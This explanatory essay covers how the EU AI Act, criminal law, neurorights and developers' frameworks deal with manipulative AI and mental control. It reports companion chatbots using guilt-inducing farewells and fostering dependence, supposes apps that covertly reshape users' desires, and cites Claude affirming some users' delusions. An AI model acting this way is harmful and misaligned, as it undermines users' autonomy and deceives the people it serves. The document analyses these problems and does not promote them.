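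A technique distorts behaviour if it appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides something she otherwise wouldn't have. A regulator only has to show that this is likely. Regulators normally ask how the technique would affect an average member of the group it targets, but they may consider a particular person if the system tailors its methods to her. That flexibility is useful because a chatbot may greatly change a few users while leaving most unaffected.

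The harm may be physical, psychological or financial. The European Commission judges whether it is significant by how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. The Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 29* page, includes harm that builds up over time. The loss of free choice does not count as a harm by itself. For example, the Commission considers a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking lawful, because the benefit to their health outweighs the discomfort. This resembles the barista's secret antidepressant, so anyone who thinks helpful control wrongs a person will find the ban too narrow.

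A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. But enforcement has started slowly. The provisions on fines took effect in August 2025, and those on national enforcement a year later. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that in March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points had entries for eight of the 27 member states. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under Article 5 in the ban's first year. Until a court rules on the ban, the Commission's interpretation of it is only a well-informed guess.

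The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) adds bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. It does not change the wording on manipulation. The new bans apply from 2 December 2026, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

### Behaviour and preferences

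Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, object that the ban protects people's behaviour and ignores their preferences. They were commenting on a draft, but the final text has the same focus. A system might change what someone wants today and so change what she does years later, when nobody would connect the two. They also point out that a system which learns people's preferences will change them, because it adapts what it shows people, which affects what they do and, in turn, what they come to like. They would extend the ban to systems that purposefully and materially distort preferences.

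The gap is smaller than they feared. The European Commission's guidelines count interference with how people form opinions and beliefs as a way of impairing their decisions, and do not require the harm to follow quickly. Suppose a system gives a woman a taste for gambling, and two years later she loses her savings. The ban could cover this if a regulator found a plausible link between the two. But the guidelines are not binding, as Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, makes clear in *Prohibited practices*. The Commission also wants regulators to interpret Article 5 narrowly, because it carries the highest fines. And if a new preference never leads to a harmful decision, the ban does not apply under any interpretation.

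Extending it would be difficult because music services, language apps and advertisements all change preferences, and a regulator would have to decide which changes are distortions. Franklin and colleagues suggest using three of the criteria from Carroll and colleagues: incentives, intent and covertness. These would permit an ordinary language app but rule out a recommender that secretly made its users more predictable. However, the regulator would need a measure of intent that could withstand a well-funded company's appeal.

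### A companion that fosters dependence

The European Commission gives the example of an app that uses emotional cues to encourage addiction-like behaviour and may cause serious harm, such as suicidal behaviour. It contrasts this with a companion app that would be lawful because it is appealing and keeps people talking without making them unhealthily attached.

Article 5(1)(b) separately bans exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It does not cover loneliness, because anyone can be lonely, but a company that exploits loneliness can still break the general ban on manipulation. If the user were a child, Article 5(1)(b) could apply, and the regulator would not have to show that the app had impaired an informed decision.

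Harm would be the hardest element to prove. The guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested mostly kept people for a few more messages, which is annoying but hardly a significant harm. The regulator would have a better case if the man stopped seeing his friends and became depressed. The company might reply that he was already withdrawing from them, and no existing study of companion apps could refute that in his case. But the regulator only has to show that significant harm was reasonably likely, so it would help if the company's internal research had found the same pattern in other users. The ban probably covers only the worst companion apps.

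### A system that makes people content with less

Suppose an employer gives its staff a well-being app that secretly makes them content with low pay. One employee who had planned to ask for a rise now decides not to. The technique is covert, she has made a decision she would not otherwise have made, and over several years she may lose thousands of euros. The ban seems to cover this if the regulator counts pay she never asked for as a financial loss.

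Suppose a retired man uses a similar app at home. Without telling him, it removes his desires to learn Italian and see Naples. He now spends his afternoons in the garden, sleeps better and saves money. A regulator could show that he cancelled his trip because of the app, but not that his health or finances had suffered. On an objective-list theory of well-being, he has lost something worth having, but the Act does not count lost ambitions as harm. He also has no wish to complain. His daughter could complain, since the Act allows anyone with grounds to suspect a breach to do so, but she would have the same trouble showing harm.

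### A mood implant with consent

The first treatment that Ruth, the depressed translator, accepted would probably be lawful, though her clinic would still have to comply with the law on medical devices. The preamble on the European Commission's page mentions that brain-machine interfaces could make manipulation easier, but it exempts medical treatment that meets legal and medical standards, such as explicit consent from the patient or her legal representative. Outside medicine, the European Commission would allow a language course to use subliminal techniques if the provider is open about them and the student freely agrees.

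Franklin and colleagues were uneasy about a therapeutic exception in the 2023 draft because the EU's medicines agency does not regulate digital therapies. That worry applies more to apps than to implants, which doctors and device regulators already supervise.

Ruth's case is harder to classify because she gave the system open-ended permission to set what she cares about. The ban does not require a device to leave its user's wish to withdraw unchanged, so other law would have to settle whether her consent was valid. If the system secretly removed her regrets, it would be using a covert technique she had not agreed to. But a regulator might again find no significant harm, because she would be continuing a treatment that was keeping her well.

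### A crime of interfering with minds

Regulators can fine Ruth's clinic, but they can't send anyone to prison. Criminal law protects minds less thoroughly than bodies. In England, the Court of Appeal held in *R v Chan-Fook* (1994) that "actual bodily harm" can include psychiatric injury but not mere emotions such as fear or distress. Under that definition, someone who made a housemate permanently cheerful by holding magnets over her head at night would not have caused her actual bodily harm.

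Bublitz and Merkel proposed a new offence in 2014 to fill this gap. It would cover severe interference with another person's mind, and a prosecutor would not have to prove a physical injury or a psychiatric illness. They would treat direct interventions, such as drugs and brain stimulation, more strictly than speech. They thought that letting victims sue would deter too few people, because courts in many European countries award damages only to compensate victims, not to punish offenders. They admit that terms such as "negative interference" are vague, and expect courts to make them more precise, as they do with other abstract laws.

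Italy's experience suggests that the vagueness could be dangerous. Its penal code once made it a crime to reduce someone to a state of total subjection. In 1968 a court sentenced the writer Aldo Braibanti to nine years in prison for this, after he had lived with a young man whose family objected. The family had the young man committed to a psychiatric hospital, where doctors gave him electric shocks, although he denied that Braibanti controlled him. Under such a law, a victim's denial can look like further proof that he is being controlled. The Constitutional Court struck the law down in 1981 because nobody could say clearly what it covered.

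Bublitz and Merkel's offence is less open to this abuse because it depends largely on the means. A prosecutor could show that a device had stimulated someone's brain without having to argue that the person's opinions were not his own. The offence would be much harder to apply fairly to a persuasive chatbot. Since 2024 it has been a crime in France to keep someone in psychological subjection through serious or repeated pressure or techniques that impair her judgement, but only if this gravely damages her health or leads her to do something gravely harmful to herself. Because it requires such harm, the French law, like the AI Act, would do little to protect the retired man in his garden.

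### New rights or existing ones

Some scholars and campaigners want to protect the mind through new human rights, called neurorights. Ligthart and colleagues describe three positions in the dispute. Advocates say that the people who drafted the existing rights could not have foreseen today's brain devices, and that courts would take too long to adapt those rights. Opponents mostly agree that the law needs to adapt, but think that new interpretations of existing rights would be enough. A third group thinks nothing has to change. Few academics defend this position in print, though Ligthart and colleagues often hear it in policy discussions.

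Bublitz, one of their co-authors, rejects neurorights. In a 2025 Universitat Oberta de Catalunya interview, *We don't need new neurorights, we should develop the ones we have*, he argues that people already have rights to freedom of thought and mental integrity. He says that announcing new rights suggests the old ones don't apply to brain devices, and that the new ones might turn out weaker. But he does want new rules. He would forbid all brain interventions that change people's minds without consent, except in extraordinary circumstances, even if this made policing harder. He also suggests a possible moratorium on non-medical brain implants and thinks new criminal offences may be necessary.

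Both sides would forbid the secret use of a mental controller, so how soon a court or parliament acts matters more to its victims than which side it chooses. Human rights directly bind only governments, not companies, so here they would mainly be useful against a state that wanted to control its own citizens. The AI Act largely leaves out that danger because it does not apply to national security.

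Chile was the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. A 2021 amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's physical and mental integrity, and requires lawmakers to give special protection to brain activity and information drawn from it. Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted the amendment, later bought a headset that records electrical activity in the brain, made by the American company Emotiv. He objected that Emotiv kept his data on its servers and charged for full access to it. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ruled in his favour, ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the device.

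Both sides can cite the case in their favor, because the court relied on both the amended guarantee of integrity and the older right to privacy, which might have been enough on its own. The case involved a device that reads the brain, so it is little guide to how the court would treat one that changed what people want.

UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology* in November 2025. It calls on governments to protect mental privacy and freedom of thought, advises against non-therapeutic use of brain devices on children, and warns employers against using them to monitor productivity. It also recommends stricter regulation of products that may influence behaviour or encourage addiction. It does not bind governments, but they may adopt its wording in national laws.

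### Brain data and companion chatbots

American states have mostly regulated information about the brain. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information their privacy laws protect, and Montana and Connecticut passed similar laws in 2025. A system that controls someone's mental state needs feedback on that state, so these laws could make a brain device harder to misuse. But users can agree to share their data, and a chatbot can infer a lot about a user's mood from what they type.

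New York and California have also passed laws on companion chatbots. Since November 2025, New York has required operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to publish how they deal with suicidal thoughts. When operators know a user is a child, they must also withhold sexually explicit material and remind the child to take breaks. People harmed by a violation of California's law can sue. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards of the kind that keep gamblers playing, but legislators removed this restriction. The final law deals with some of the worst consequences of dependence but does not forbid companies to encourage it.

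China has gone further on paper, with rules on human-like AI services that took effect on 15 July 2026. The South China Morning Post reported beforehand that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents. The draft that regulators published in December 2025 would have forbidden companies to design such services to replace users' social lives, control their psychology or make them dependent. It also proposed a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A ban on designing for psychological control would prohibit the aim itself, even if nobody had yet been harmed. But these rules apply to companies and give citizens no protection against a government that wants to shape their opinions. The draft also required services to respect the state's official values.

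### Developers' own rules

The leading developers disagree about whether manipulation belongs with the most serious dangers of AI, such as help with biological weapons. Google DeepMind decided that it does, and in September 2025 added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, with a threshold for models that could systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings and so cause severe harm.

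OpenAI, by contrast, stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk in April 2025 and said it would deal with it through its usage policies and the *Model Spec*, its rules for how models should behave. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, had tracked persuasion. The highest risk level described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests, which is about as near to full mental control as a company's threshold has come. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* focuses on dangers such as weapons, sabotage and automated AI research, and has no separate threshold for manipulation.

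All three companies have nevertheless signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. The code commits them to assess four large-scale risks, including the risk that a model could help distort the behaviour or beliefs of whole populations or powerful decision-makers. So OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed in Europe to examine a risk that their own frameworks leave out. The code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it are binding. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

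Developers also write rules for ordinary conversations. The *Model Spec* tells OpenAI's models not to flatter users, and not to manipulate them or hide relevant facts to steer them towards the model's own agenda. It also says models should support users' ties to other people. OpenAI also promises there not to let anyone use its models for large-scale manipulation or to undermine human autonomy.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, allows Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means such as evidence, sound argument, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant. Claude should treat it as a warning sign if it would be uncomfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. It may let people rely on it if they would approve of this on reflection. That test would be useless for a system that could produce the approval itself. Businesses that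 use Claude may restrict what it does, but may not have it manipulate their own customers.

These rules are stricter than European law in that they apply even if the user benefits. The chatbot that secretly helped smokers to quit would break Anthropic's rule but comply with the AI Act. Company rules are also easier to change than a law, as OpenAI showed when it stopped tracking persuasion, and models do not always follow them. In conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, Claude told some users that their delusions were true.

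### What a system with full control could lawfully do

Article 5 of the AI Act would not stop a European company from building such a system and acquiring the power to control people's mental states. The Act does not apply to research and development before a product reaches the market, and the European Commission expressly mentions experiments with manipulative features as exempt. The company would still have to respect other laws and the ethical rules for experiments on people, and the Act would apply if it tested the system on the public in real-world conditions. Until then, people who might one day be subject to that power would have no complaint under the ban, even though on Pettit's theory they would already have lost some of their freedom.

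The company could then sell the system openly to adults who agreed to have their moods or tastes changed. It could also use the system on some of them in secret without breaching Article 5, if this didn't damage their health or finances or make them a danger to others. Secret use might well break other laws. Data protection law would require a legal basis for processing information about their minds, and consumer law forbids many misleading practices whether or not they cause significant harm. But none of these laws is mainly about a person's right to form her own wishes.

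The Act would not restrict a security service's use of the system, but the service would still have to respect human rights. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, which might cover a husband who used the system on his wife at home. The Commission does not regard crimes as purely personal, so whether he was exempt could depend on whether his country had made it a crime to interfere with someone's mind. Even if he was exempt, the company that sold him the system would have had to guard against foreseeable misuse.

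Bublitz's proposed default prohibition would close much of this gap. It would protect the retired man and the wife from secret interventions in their brains, and no one would have to show that they were worse off. Legislators would still have to decide how to treat a system that worked by conversation alone, and whether to let people like Ruth sign away control of their minds.
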